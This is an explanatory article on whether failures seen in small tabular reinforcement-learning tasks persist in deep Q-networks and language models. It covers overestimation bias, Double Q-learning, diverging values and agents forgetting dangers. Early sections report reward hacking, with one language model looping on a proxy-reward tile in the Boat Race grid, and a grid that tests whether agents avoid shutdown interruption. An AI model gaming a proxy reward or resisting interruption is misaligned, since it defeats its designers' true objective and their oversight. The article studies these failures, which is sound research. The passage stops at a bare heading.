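# Whether failures found in small tabular reinforcement-learning tasks persist under function approximation and scale

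## From value tables to neural networks and language models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. Researchers often study how agents go wrong in very small tasks, such as a corridor of five cells or an eight-by-eight grid. There they can store a separate number for every situation the agent could meet, work out the best behaviour exactly, and see where the agent departs from it. The agents that people now deploy are neural networks, and increasingly language models that act by writing text. It is not obvious whether failures found in small tasks carry over to them. A better learner may simply find failures caused by the reward sooner, while failures caused by the way a small agent stores what it has learned may have no counterpart in a larger one.

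The Boat Race grid shows how hard it is to predict whether a failure in a small task will persist in language models. The agent moves around a small circuit and collects reward for stepping onto arrow tiles, while the designer wants it to complete laps. The reward the agent receives for arrow tiles is called the proxy reward. Completing laps is the true objective, which the designer measures separately and does not show to the agent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the grid to several language models without training them on it or telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and straight back off it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, completed laps. Testing only one of these models could therefore suggest either that the loophole persists in language models or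 that it is a quirk of weaker learners.

### Learning with a table

Researchers usually describe such a task formally as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For safety research, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) adds a second function, R*, which measures how well the agent does what the designer wants and which the agent never observes. When R and R* differ, the reward is misspecified. An agent is reward hacking when it gains the proxy reward, R, in a way that does not serve the true objective, R*.

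A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that has the action values of the best policy can act optimally just by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

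Q-learning estimates those values from experience. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest value stored for any action in the next state. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a target, and the update closes a fraction of that gap.

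Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor with three ordinary cells and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and only the bottom exit pays a reward, of 1. Every entry in the table starts at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate η is 1. In the first episode the agent eventually steps down from the third cell into the exit, so the entry for "third cell, down" becomes 1. In the second episode it steps down from the second cell to the third and receives no reward, but the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the entry for "second cell, down" becomes 0.9. (With a learning rate of one half it would have risen only to 0.45.) The entry for "first cell, down" stays at 0 until the third episode, when it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

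This update uses bootstrapping and off-policy learning, both of which matter later. Bootstrapping means moving one value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. For example, the second cell's value was updated from the estimate for the third cell, not from the reward itself. Off-policy learning means learning about one way of acting from data produced by another. Q-learning can use exploratory moves, old data or somebody else's logs because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent does next.

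A strictly tabular agent stores a separate value or action probability for every state, so learning about one state changes no other. This is why information about the reward moved up the corridor only one cell per episode, and also why theorists can prove so much about tabular agents. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, tabular Q-learning provably converges to the values of the best policy. If an agent meets those conditions and still behaves badly by the designer's standard, the fault must lie in the reward or the description of the task, not in the learning algorithm. The cause is rarely so easy to isolate in larger agents. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

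### Shared parameters, more actions and a head start

Three things change between the corridor and a language model. First, function approximation replaces the table, because the number of states grows too quickly to list them all. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves needs at most 400 entries, but adding a single movable box multiplies the number of states by nearly a hundred, and each further object multiplies it again. Function approximation computes values or action probabilities from shared parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, so learning about one state changes the estimates for others. This can let an agent that has learned to avoid one pit avoid others without falling into them first, but it can also make a correct estimate wrong.

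The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced as a form of Q-learning from raw screen pixels. By 2015 the same network design had learned 49 Atari games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The network takes in four consecutive frames and outputs a value for each action, and training reduces the squared gap between that value and the Q-learning target. Two additions keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions and draws random batches from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. A target network supplies the value of the next state. It is a frozen copy of the weights that the algorithm refreshes periodically. Without this copy, each update would also shift its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*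 (2015) reports that both additions dramatically improved performance. Tabular Q-learning doesn't need a frozen copy to converge, so DQN's use of one is a sign that function approximation introduced a new kind of problem.

The second change is in the number of actions. The corridor has two, and the Atari joystick has a handful. When a language model writes, each word fragment, or token, is an action, and the tokens it can choose from at each step are its token-level action space. The Markov formalism still applies. In Murphy's account, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the text is complete. But Q-learning has to find the highest-valued action at each step, which is easy only when there are few actions.

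Policy-gradient methods avoid that search by adjusting the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the agent act, adds up the return G, and moves the policy's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the chosen action more likely. A large return therefore increases the action's probability strongly. In practice, one subtracts a baseline from G, typically the return the agent expects from that state, so that an action becomes more likely only when its return exceeds the baseline. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate this baseline.

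Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does without the critic. The saving is considerable, since the critic is typically as large as the model itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, often about eight, and scores each against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

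Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. If two attempts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group gives the model no direction for improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related algorithms, because its whole signal comes from comparing attempts at the same prompt. The standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes occasionally.

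A value table filled with zeros gives every action the same value, whereas a language model starts with a pretrained prior, the tendencies it learned before receiving any reward in the task. This prior determines the model's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good answers or action sequences before reinforcement learning begins. Murphy reports a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gave DeepSeek's R1-Zero model new abilities, such as checking its own reasoning. He describes the general view that the base model had already met such patterns in its training data. On that view, reinforcement learning exposes or amplifies what is already there. When experimenters started from a base model without those patterns, reinforcement learning did not produce them.

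A prior can help an agent find its first reward when it would otherwise search for a very long time. But it can also cause an exploration failure, in which the agent settles on a worse policy because it tried the better one too rarely or never. A model that starts with a fairly good policy may collect enough reward from it to stop trying alternatives, whereas a table of zeros starts with no preference among actions.

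### What counts as the same failure

A symptom is what an observer can measure, such as a low score on the true objective, and the mechanism is the process that produced it. A failure persists, in the sense that matters for safety, when the larger agent shows the same symptom through the same mechanism. It disappears when the conditions that produced it no longer hold. It worsens when the same mechanism does more damage, for example by widening the gap between proxy reward and true objective. It changes form when the old mechanism produces different behaviour, or when a new mechanism produces the old behaviour.

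A failure can disappear in a larger model because the algorithm changed rather than because the scale did. GRPO averages the rewards of completed attempts and does not bootstrap from a learned value, so a failure that depends on one wrong value estimate feeding another has no direct way to arise in a model trained with it. The same would be true of a very small model, and the failure could still occur in a large agent that does learn values by bootstrapping.

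In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, one tile may interrupt the agent and hold it in place, and the designer wants the agent not to try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the true objective, against an estimated maximum of about 40. But its written reasoning shows that it mistook the letter marking the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. An evaluation that measured only behaviour would record this as safe, yet the good score depended on the misreading and might have disappeared if the tile had been marked with a different letter.

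The Boat Race result is ambiguous for a similar reason. GPT-5-mini's loop resembles textbook reward hacking, but across 100 episodes the model averaged 9.43 in the proxy reward it was supposedly exploiting, while the lap-completing Qwen model averaged 24.07. This suggests weak exploration or planning at least as much as a reward that favours looping. The averages cannot settle the question, because they cover whole episodes, and in the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate the loop began only after step 36 of a possible 50. In practice, if laps yield more proxy reward than loops, more capable agents should drift towards laps without any change to the reward, but if loops yield as much or more, greater capability will not help.

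### Small tasks and tabular agents

A good deal of the safety research done in gridworlds is not tabular. Leike and colleagues built worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells with four moves, which a table could handle in most cases, but they tested agents that use deep networks. These were A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden performance function wherever it differed from that reward. Çağatan and Zhao describe these grids as traditionally tabular, which fits the size of the worlds better than it fits the agents in the original experiments.

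The size of the task and the form of the agent can vary independently, so a result from a deep network in a tiny world is evidence about function approximation, but not about the effect of a larger world. A language model's result in the same grid is harder to interpret because, unlike a table, the model shares parameters, chooses among tokens, and starts with a prior. If one fails where the other succeeds, the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. Q-learning allows a much cleaner test, since the same update can run on a table or a network while the task stays the same.

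## Overestimated action values

The Q-learning target includes the largest of the next state's estimated action values. While the agent is still learning, each estimate contains some error, and the largest is likely to be one whose error is positive. The target is therefore too high on average, even when each estimate is correct on average, an effect called maximisation bias. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be someone who overvalued the prize.

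Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Any one estimate averages 0, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. With only two actions the figure would be 0.56. In general,

E[max Q(s′, a)] ≥ max E[Q(s′, a)]

The bias grows with the number of actions and the size of the errors, and it does not depend on the errors being normally distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bias is exactly (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, or about 0.82 for ten.

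Bootstrapping then carries the excess back to earlier states. If an action in an earlier state leads to this one without reward, and γ is 0.9, the target for that action averages 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, though the action is worth 0. One step further back, the excess is still about 1.25. Discounting shrinks it at each step, but the maximum taken at any state with several actions can add to it. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows for the tabular case that if the errors in the initial table average zero, the expected error never becomes negative.

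Overestimation does no harm if it raises every value by the same amount, because the ranking of actions stays the same. It can cause errors when some parts of a task are noisier or offer more actions than others, because values there are overestimated more.

### A table that prefers the noisy side

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) isolates the problem in a task with two decision points. From the starting state A, moving right ends the episode with reward 0. Moving left gives reward 0 and leads to state B, which offers many actions that each end the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left therefore yields an average reward of −0.1. But some of the many noisy estimates in B will be above zero for a while, so their maximum makes B's value appear positive.

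The agent in this example picks a random action 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would go left in 5% of episodes. Averaged over 10,000 runs, tabular Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, and its rate of going left never quite falls to 5%. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) ran the same task in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* and found that Q-learning still went left at nearly twice the optimal rate after 500 episodes.

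This doesn't contradict the proof that tabular Q-learning converges, since that proof requires a shrinking learning rate and the textbook agent keeps its rate at 0.1. But even when the proof's conditions hold, convergence in the limit can be of little practical use. Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets that nearly all lose about five cents per dollar on average, and the option of walking away, worth 0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a learning rate that shrank as the proof requires, the agent valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Each bet returns the player to the same table, so every entry bootstraps from the maximum over the same 170 noisy entries, and overestimates in some entries raise the others. A learning rate that shrank more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60, still far too high for a losing bet.

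Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, give a lower bound on the bias for one branch of a task like the textbook's. If k actions give normally distributed rewards with the same mean and standard deviation σ, and the agent has made Nk tries in total, then under a condition on how it spreads those tries,

bias ≥ γ / √(π ln 2) · σ√(ln k) / √N

Their proof compares the agent with an idealised learner that tries every action N times before passing any value back. They show that this learner has the smaller bias, then apply a known lower bound on the expected maximum of independent normal variables. With ten actions, σ = 1, γ = 1 and one try per action, the bound is about 1.03, which is consistent with the exact 1.54 above. The bound shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many tries. After 100 tries of each action it is still about 0.10, as large as the difference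 between left and right in Sutton and Barto's task.

### Two tables

The bias arises because the same numbers both choose the best action and say how good it is. Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and flips a coin at every step to decide which to update. If the coin picks Q_A, the update is

a\* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, ·)

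Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

and otherwise the tables swap roles. In the example of ten worthless actions, Q_A still picks the action with the luckiest error. But Q_B has learned from different experience, so its error for that action is independent and averages 0, and so does the target. The method needs twice the memory but no more computation per step, and it converges under much the same conditions as Q-learning. On Sutton and Barto's task it is almost unaffected by the bias.

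Double Q-learning can also underestimate action values. When the actions differ in true value, Q_A will sometimes pick an inferior one, and Q_B will value it correctly. The target is then an average over better and worse actions, which cannot exceed the value of the best action and usually falls below it.

Whether overestimation matters depends on where the noise is. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) varied the textbook task by setting the average reward in B above or below zero. When it was below zero, Double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When it was above zero, so that the noisy side was the right choice, ordinary Q-learning was fastest and Double Q-learning settled on the worse policy. Overestimation had accidentally encouraged exploration. It is an unreliable way to do so, because deliberate optimism usually favours actions the agent has rarely tried,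 whereas the roulette values were still inflated after 100,000 updates.

Döring and colleagues combine the two cases in one task, with a profitable branch, a losing branch and an exit worth 0. If the losing branch has noisier rewards or more actions, Q-learning can prefer it for a long time, while Double Q-learning can undervalue both branches and prefer the exit. No fixed correction suits both sides. Their algorithm, ADDQ, uses the spread of estimated returns to decide how to weight the Q-learning and Double Q-learning updates in each state.

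An agent can also behave better without estimating values much more accurately. In van Hasselt's small grid world, where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, Double Q-learning obtained clearly more reward than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36. It had presumably learned to rank the actions better without learning their actual values.

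### The same bias in deep Q-networks

A table needs some randomness in the rewards or transitions to produce lasting errors of this kind, but a neural network does not. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* by taking ten actions of identical value and fitting a polynomial to noise-free samples for each. The samples for each action left out different states, so the ten curves disagreed, and their maximum was above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample, overestimated more because it swung further between the samples.

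They then looked for the bias in DQN on 49 Atari games. The games were deterministic and the network was large for its time, so this was close to a best case. At regular points in training, they averaged the highest estimated action value over the states the agent visited. After training, they ran the best learned policy and measured its discounted return. Without bias, the two should agree at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose.

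Double DQN, their remedy, makes a very small change. Instead of leaving both jobs to the frozen target network, it has the current network pick the next action and the frozen one evaluate it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; frozen weights), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, ·; current weights)

Changing only the target raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Learning on Asterix and Wizard of Wor also became much more stable. Off-policy learning with function approximation can be unstable for other reasons, but because nothing else had changed, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver attributed the earlier collapses on these two games to overestimation.

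The median score hides differences between individual games. On Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating action values. On Centipede, the score fell from about 8,300 with DQN to 4,100 with Double DQN, and scores also fell on Asteroids and Atlantis. The settings had been tuned for DQN, which may explain some of these drops.

Noisy rewards add to the problem when the agent also has to generalise. Lan and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, where the agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley, using a simple form of function approximation that divides the car's position and speed into overlapping tiles. They kept the average reward at −1 per step but increased the noise around it. At low noise the algorithms performed about equally well. At the highest noise level, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still had runs of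 more than 400 steps after many episodes. Their method, which keeps several estimates and takes the lowest for each action before maximising, was much more stable.

### What Double DQN left out

Double DQN was the standard deep version of Double Q-learning for ten years, but it used only part of the tabular method. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the frozen network is an earlier copy of the current one, so the two are strongly correlated. If the current network overestimates an action's value, the copy probably does too. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical and the Double DQN target is the same as the ordinary Q-learning target. In their experiments, Double DQN still overestimated on all 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents never earned any reward.

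They identify three features that make tabular Double Q-learning work: one estimator chooses the action and another evaluates it, the agent trains both estimators with each using the other in its targets, and each piece of experience trains only one of them. Double DQN has only the first. Deep Double Q-learning (DDQL) adds the other two. Its single network has two output layers that each give a full set of action values, and it trains them on different random batches from the same replay buffer. This only approximates the tabular separation of data, because a stored transition can appear in one output's batch and later in the other's.

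DDQL outscored Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less on 42. Its aggregate score, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 31% higher. DDQL updates its network half as often, which alone could have slowed the build-up of errors. When the researchers doubled its update rate on 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Less overestimation cannot fully explain why DDQL plays better. On at least five of the 47 games where play improved, overestimation did not fall. Stronger evidence comes from variants that overestimated less but played worse. Giving each estimator its own network, as a faithful copy of the two tables would require, cut overestimation so far that many values became too low, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Giving each estimator its own replay buffer as well cut overestimation further and made play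 substantially worse.

Keeping two tables separate takes more memory and divides the data between them, but does no other harm, because they have nothing to share that would help either one learn. Two networks with common layers can both use what those layers learn about the screen, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that the shared layers also cause much of the remaining overestimation. The failure therefore persists in deep networks through the same mechanism, with approximation error adding noise. The remedy also carries over, but it is less effective because it relies on independent estimates, and the layer sharing that helps networks learn makes the estimates less independent.

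### Training methods without the maximum

Most methods for training language models do not take the maximum over estimated action values that causes this bias. REINFORCE and GRPO do not learn action values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a critic, usually bootstraps from it, so the critic's errors can spread from later tokens to earlier ones. But the critic estimates how well the current policy will do from the text so far, without maximising over possible next tokens, so its targets do not favour upward errors. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has no value targets.

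The bias can appear even when the formula has no explicit maximum. Some robot-control methods train the policy to choose the action the critic rates highest, which has much the same effect. Lan and colleagues describe how one of these methods, TD3, counters the bias by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. Choosing whichever of many sampled answers a learned reward model scores highest also favours positive errors, but these errors are in the reward, and bootstrapping does not spread them.

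A language model trained by Q-learning over tokens would have the same overestimation problem, with far more actions than a joystick offers. For 50,000 tokens with independent normal errors, the inequality behind the ADDQ bound puts the expected maximum between about 2.2 and 4.7 standard deviations above the truth, compared with 1.54 for ten actions. Errors in a real network would not be independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

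## Diverging values and forgotten dangers

Q-learning overestimates values both in tabular tasks and with neural networks. Other failures do not occur in tabular agents, so tests on those agents cannot find them. These failures arise when an update meant for one state changes the agent's estimates for another. Value estimates can then grow without limit, or the agent can again run into dangers it had learned to avoid.

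### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a very small example of diverging values in 1997. In its simplest version, one state always leads to a second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The agent estimates both values from a single weight, w, using w for the first state and 2w for the second. Setting w to 0 would make both estimates correct.

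Suppose w starts at 1 and the agent updates only the first state. The target is the discounted value of the second state, 2γw, and the change in w is proportional to the gap between the target and the current estimate:

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

If γ is above one half, this gap has the same sign as w, so every update moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by a factor of 1.098 per update, or about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. Each update would close a tenth of the gap if the target stayed fixed, but raising w by 1 also raises the target by 1.98, so the gap widens.

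Separate table entries prevent this. If the two entries start at 1 and 2, updating only the first moves it towards 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is wrong but bounded, because the second entry stays at 2. Each update to the second state shrinks its entry by 0.1%, so with enough data from both states, both values go to 0.

The single weight, w, can also reach 0 if the data contain the two states in the right proportions. At these settings, an update to the second state lowers w by 0.4%, while an update to the first raises it by 9.8%, so w shrinks overall only if the first state supplies less than about 4% of the data. An agent that learns from its own long run through the task easily meets this condition because it leaves the first state at once and never returns, but logs collected by someone else may not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example in which 99% of the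 transitions come from the first state and w diverges. Even an equal split would far exceed the 4% threshold.

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of these are safe together. In the example, the agent could remove one of the three by keeping two entries, learning from the actual return (0) instead of an estimate, or sampling states as often as the task visits them. The survey uses this to explain why TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, succeeded while Q-learning diverged in a six-state example that Leemon Baird published in 1995. TD-Gammon used bootstrapping and function approximation, but it learned the values of the same policy that generated its games.

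### An extra parameter and a frozen copy

Deep Q-networks combine all three parts of the triad, yet they learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, first added a second learnable number, u, to the two-state example, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updated both states equally often. The original version diverged, but in the new one the values rose sharply at first and then converged to 0.

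The extra parameter works because it changes the ratio between the two values. When u is 0, the second value is twice the first. As u grows, the two become nearly equal. For γ = 0.99 and small steps, u rises towards 48, where the values are 49w and 50w. The first state's target is then 49.5w, only 0.5w above its estimate, and the second state's target is 0.5w below its own. The update to w weights these errors by 49 and 50, so the upward push is proportional to 24.5w and the downward pull to 25w, and w shrinks. The agent needed enough flexibility to keep the second value close to the first, though its errors became very large along the way.

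Despite DQN's success, its frozen copy of the network does not always prevent divergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) explains that the copy turns each stage of learning between refreshes into an ordinary least-squares regression. In the original example, however, w climbs towards 1.98 times its old value during each stage, and the next refresh raises the target again. Ten long stages would multiply w by about 926. Van Hasselt and his co-authors confirm that the weight still diverges, though more slowly.

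*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a frozen copy can guarantee convergence, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear approximator, if the refresh rate is well tuned and certain regularity conditions hold. The two-state example cannot satisfy those conditions when the agent updates only the first state, because w grows between refreshes however often the copy is refreshed.

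### Soft divergence on Atari

Van Hasselt and his co-authors then tested variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They varied the rule for computing targets, the number of real rewards the agent adds up before it bootstraps, the size of the network, and how strongly replay favours transitions with large errors. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on every game, for about 20 million frames per run.

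The experiment limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. The researchers called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence. This criterion is generous because most achievable values were much smaller than 100.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which bootstraps from the network it is updating, but no run diverged without bound. The estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra parameter.

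The researchers devised inverse double Q-learning to separate the effects of the deadly triad from those of maximisation bias. The frozen network picks the next action and the current network evaluates it, which reduces the bias but still bootstraps from the network being updated. This method soft-diverged in 33% of runs. Double Q-learning, which also reduces the bias but evaluates with the frozen network, soft-diverged in only about 10%. A good part of what looks like the deadly triad in plain Q-learning therefore comes from overestimation, which also occurs in tabular Q-learning.

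The amount of bootstrapping had an even larger effect. One-step Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs, compared with 21% when the agent summed ten real rewards before using an estimate. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which moves the data further from the agent's own behaviour, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for Double Q-learning. Both results match the prediction from the two-state example.

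Network size did not behave as predicted. Van Hasselt and his co-authors expected larger networks to act more like tables and diverge less. With plain Q-learning, the smallest networks soft-diverged in 53% of runs and larger ones in 67%. With Double Q-learning the rate stayed near 10% at every size, which suggests that the larger networks were mostly amplifying overestimation. (Double Q-learning also uses a frozen target, so the comparison cannot settle this.)

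Unrealistic values generally went with poor play, but large networks achieved the best scores even though they had the most extreme estimates under plain Q-learning. Some agents with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because they still ranked actions roughly correctly. The best single setting used plain Q-learning with a large network and ten real rewards before bootstrapping. Soft divergence signals a problem with the value estimates, but the agent's behaviour has to be checked separately.

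### Why another study favoured large networks

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They trained networks on eight tasks small enough to solve exactly, including four gridworlds, a cliff walk and a simplified Mountain Car. Larger networks learned better policies and more accurate values. Only 0.9% of runs diverged, as judged by a tenfold excess in the largest value.

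Fu and colleagues' main test of network size removed most of the noise from Q-learning. They gave the algorithm the rules of the task, so it could compute the exact target for every state and action. It weighted all the targets equally and fitted the network to the whole set before computing new ones. They then compared the final values with the correct ones and with the closest approximation to them that the same network could represent. The values from small networks were often far from even that approximation. Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network has to represent every intermediate set of values on the way to the solution, which small networks cannot do.

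Van Hasselt and his co-authors recorded whether an estimate ever left the possible range while an agent learned from its own limited experience, while Fu and colleagues measured how good the solution was after fitting exact targets. A network whose values rose to a million and then recovered would therefore count as a failure in the first study but could count as a success in the second. Using exact targets for every action also removes the sampling noise that a flexible network could otherwise fit and the maximum over actions could then select.

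In other experiments, Fu and colleagues brought sampling back and found that networks did overfit, but large ones still performed best. So both studies support using a large network, and their findings about its stability conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Flexibility helps a network fit each target without disturbing the others, as a table would, but it also lets the network fit errors in the targets, which bootstrapping can then spread.

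With a linear approximator, values can grow without bound even if every state and action has some weight in the data. The two-state example diverges with an equal split. An appendix to the study argues that such divergence is impossible, but it assumes a fixed limit on the error in each round of fitting, and in the example that error grows with w.

### Divergence and loss of plasticity in wider networks

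By 2026, researchers were training much larger value networks and reusing each experience more often. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of doing both in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They mainly used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) on simulated walking robots. SAC is an off-policy method in which a policy network picks actions and bootstrapped critics estimate their values. Fu and colleagues had also varied the network in SAC, and found that large networks performed best and rarely diverged.

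Bu and colleagues gave their critics two layers of 2,048 units and deliberately left out the normalisation that large critics usually have. They stopped a run when the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value passed a million. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with 16 updates per step, all ten runs with wide critics passed one of these limits within 30,000 steps. None of the 24 runs with the standard 256 units did so within 40,000 steps. The wide networks also trained on larger batches, so width may not be the only cause.

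At four updates per step, 31 of 64 Walker2d runs diverged within 80,000 steps, although they differed only in their random seed. Most of the other 33 were probably heading for divergence too, since the values in 30 of them were still rising at the end. A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence that a configuration is stable.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, prevented divergence within the same budget. In 32 pairs of new runs, none of the normalised critics diverged, while 17 of the plain ones did. But normalisation also considerably reduced performance, at least on this task. In the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return was 84.8 with normalisation and 251.7 without it.

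Researchers often group diverging values with loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data after long training on changing targets. Two common signs are dormant units, which have almost stopped responding to any input, and a fall in the number of independent features the network uses. Tables don't have this problem, because updating one entry cannot affect how readily another changes.

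Bu and colleagues found that dormant units and diverging values can occur separately. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, more than three quarters of the units went dormant, yet the values stayed bounded and the return kept rising for 60,000 steps. On Walker2d, the share of dormant units at step 15,000 did not predict which runs would diverge, but the early growth of the values did. Given one run that diverged and one that did not, early growth ranked them correctly about 78% of the time on Walker2d and about 98% on Ant, a four-legged robot. Someone monitoring only dormant units could therefore miss runs that are about to diverge.

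The paper's title calls the collapse of a network's features recoverable, which is fair for the shorter runs, but the collapse is not harmless. Periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critic improved the final return in all six paired comparisons. One run that continued to 200,000 steps ended at less than half its best return, with values above 1,000, and never triggered the guard. The early warning needs calibrating for each configuration, and it did no better than chance with TD3, a related algorithm.

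### Dangers that drop out of the data

An agent's value estimates can stay bounded and still become wrong about a danger it no longer meets. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some noise, and gives a reward equal to the position the player moved from. A player who goes past either edge falls off, which ends the episode. The best policy is to climb to some point short of the right edge and turn back whenever the player passes that point.

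A DQN agent quickly learned nearly this policy, then lost it. As training continued, it alternated between turning back in time to avoid a fall and always moving right. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that the rate of falls became constant despite further training. The same thing happened on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times.

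The agent's success at avoiding falls eventually causes it to fall again. Early in training, it learns from falls to stay away from the edge, and its new experience then contains no falls. Because the replay buffer has limited space, newer transitions gradually replace the old falls. Even if the buffer kept everything, the falls would be sampled less and less often. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning that higher positions yield more reward, and because its weights are shared, this raises its estimates near the edge too. Eventually the network rates moving right as the best action everywhere, the agent falls, and the cycle repeats. A larger penalty for falling does not solve the problem, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the fall.

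A table that divided the hill into a hundred positions would keep its low values near the edge until the agent returned there and updated them. Lipton and his co-authors also tested an on-policy variant of DQN, and the failures still recurred. Forgetting can therefore occur without all three parts of the deadly triad, but it needs shared parameters and a policy that changes which situations appear in its own training data.

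### Intrinsic fear

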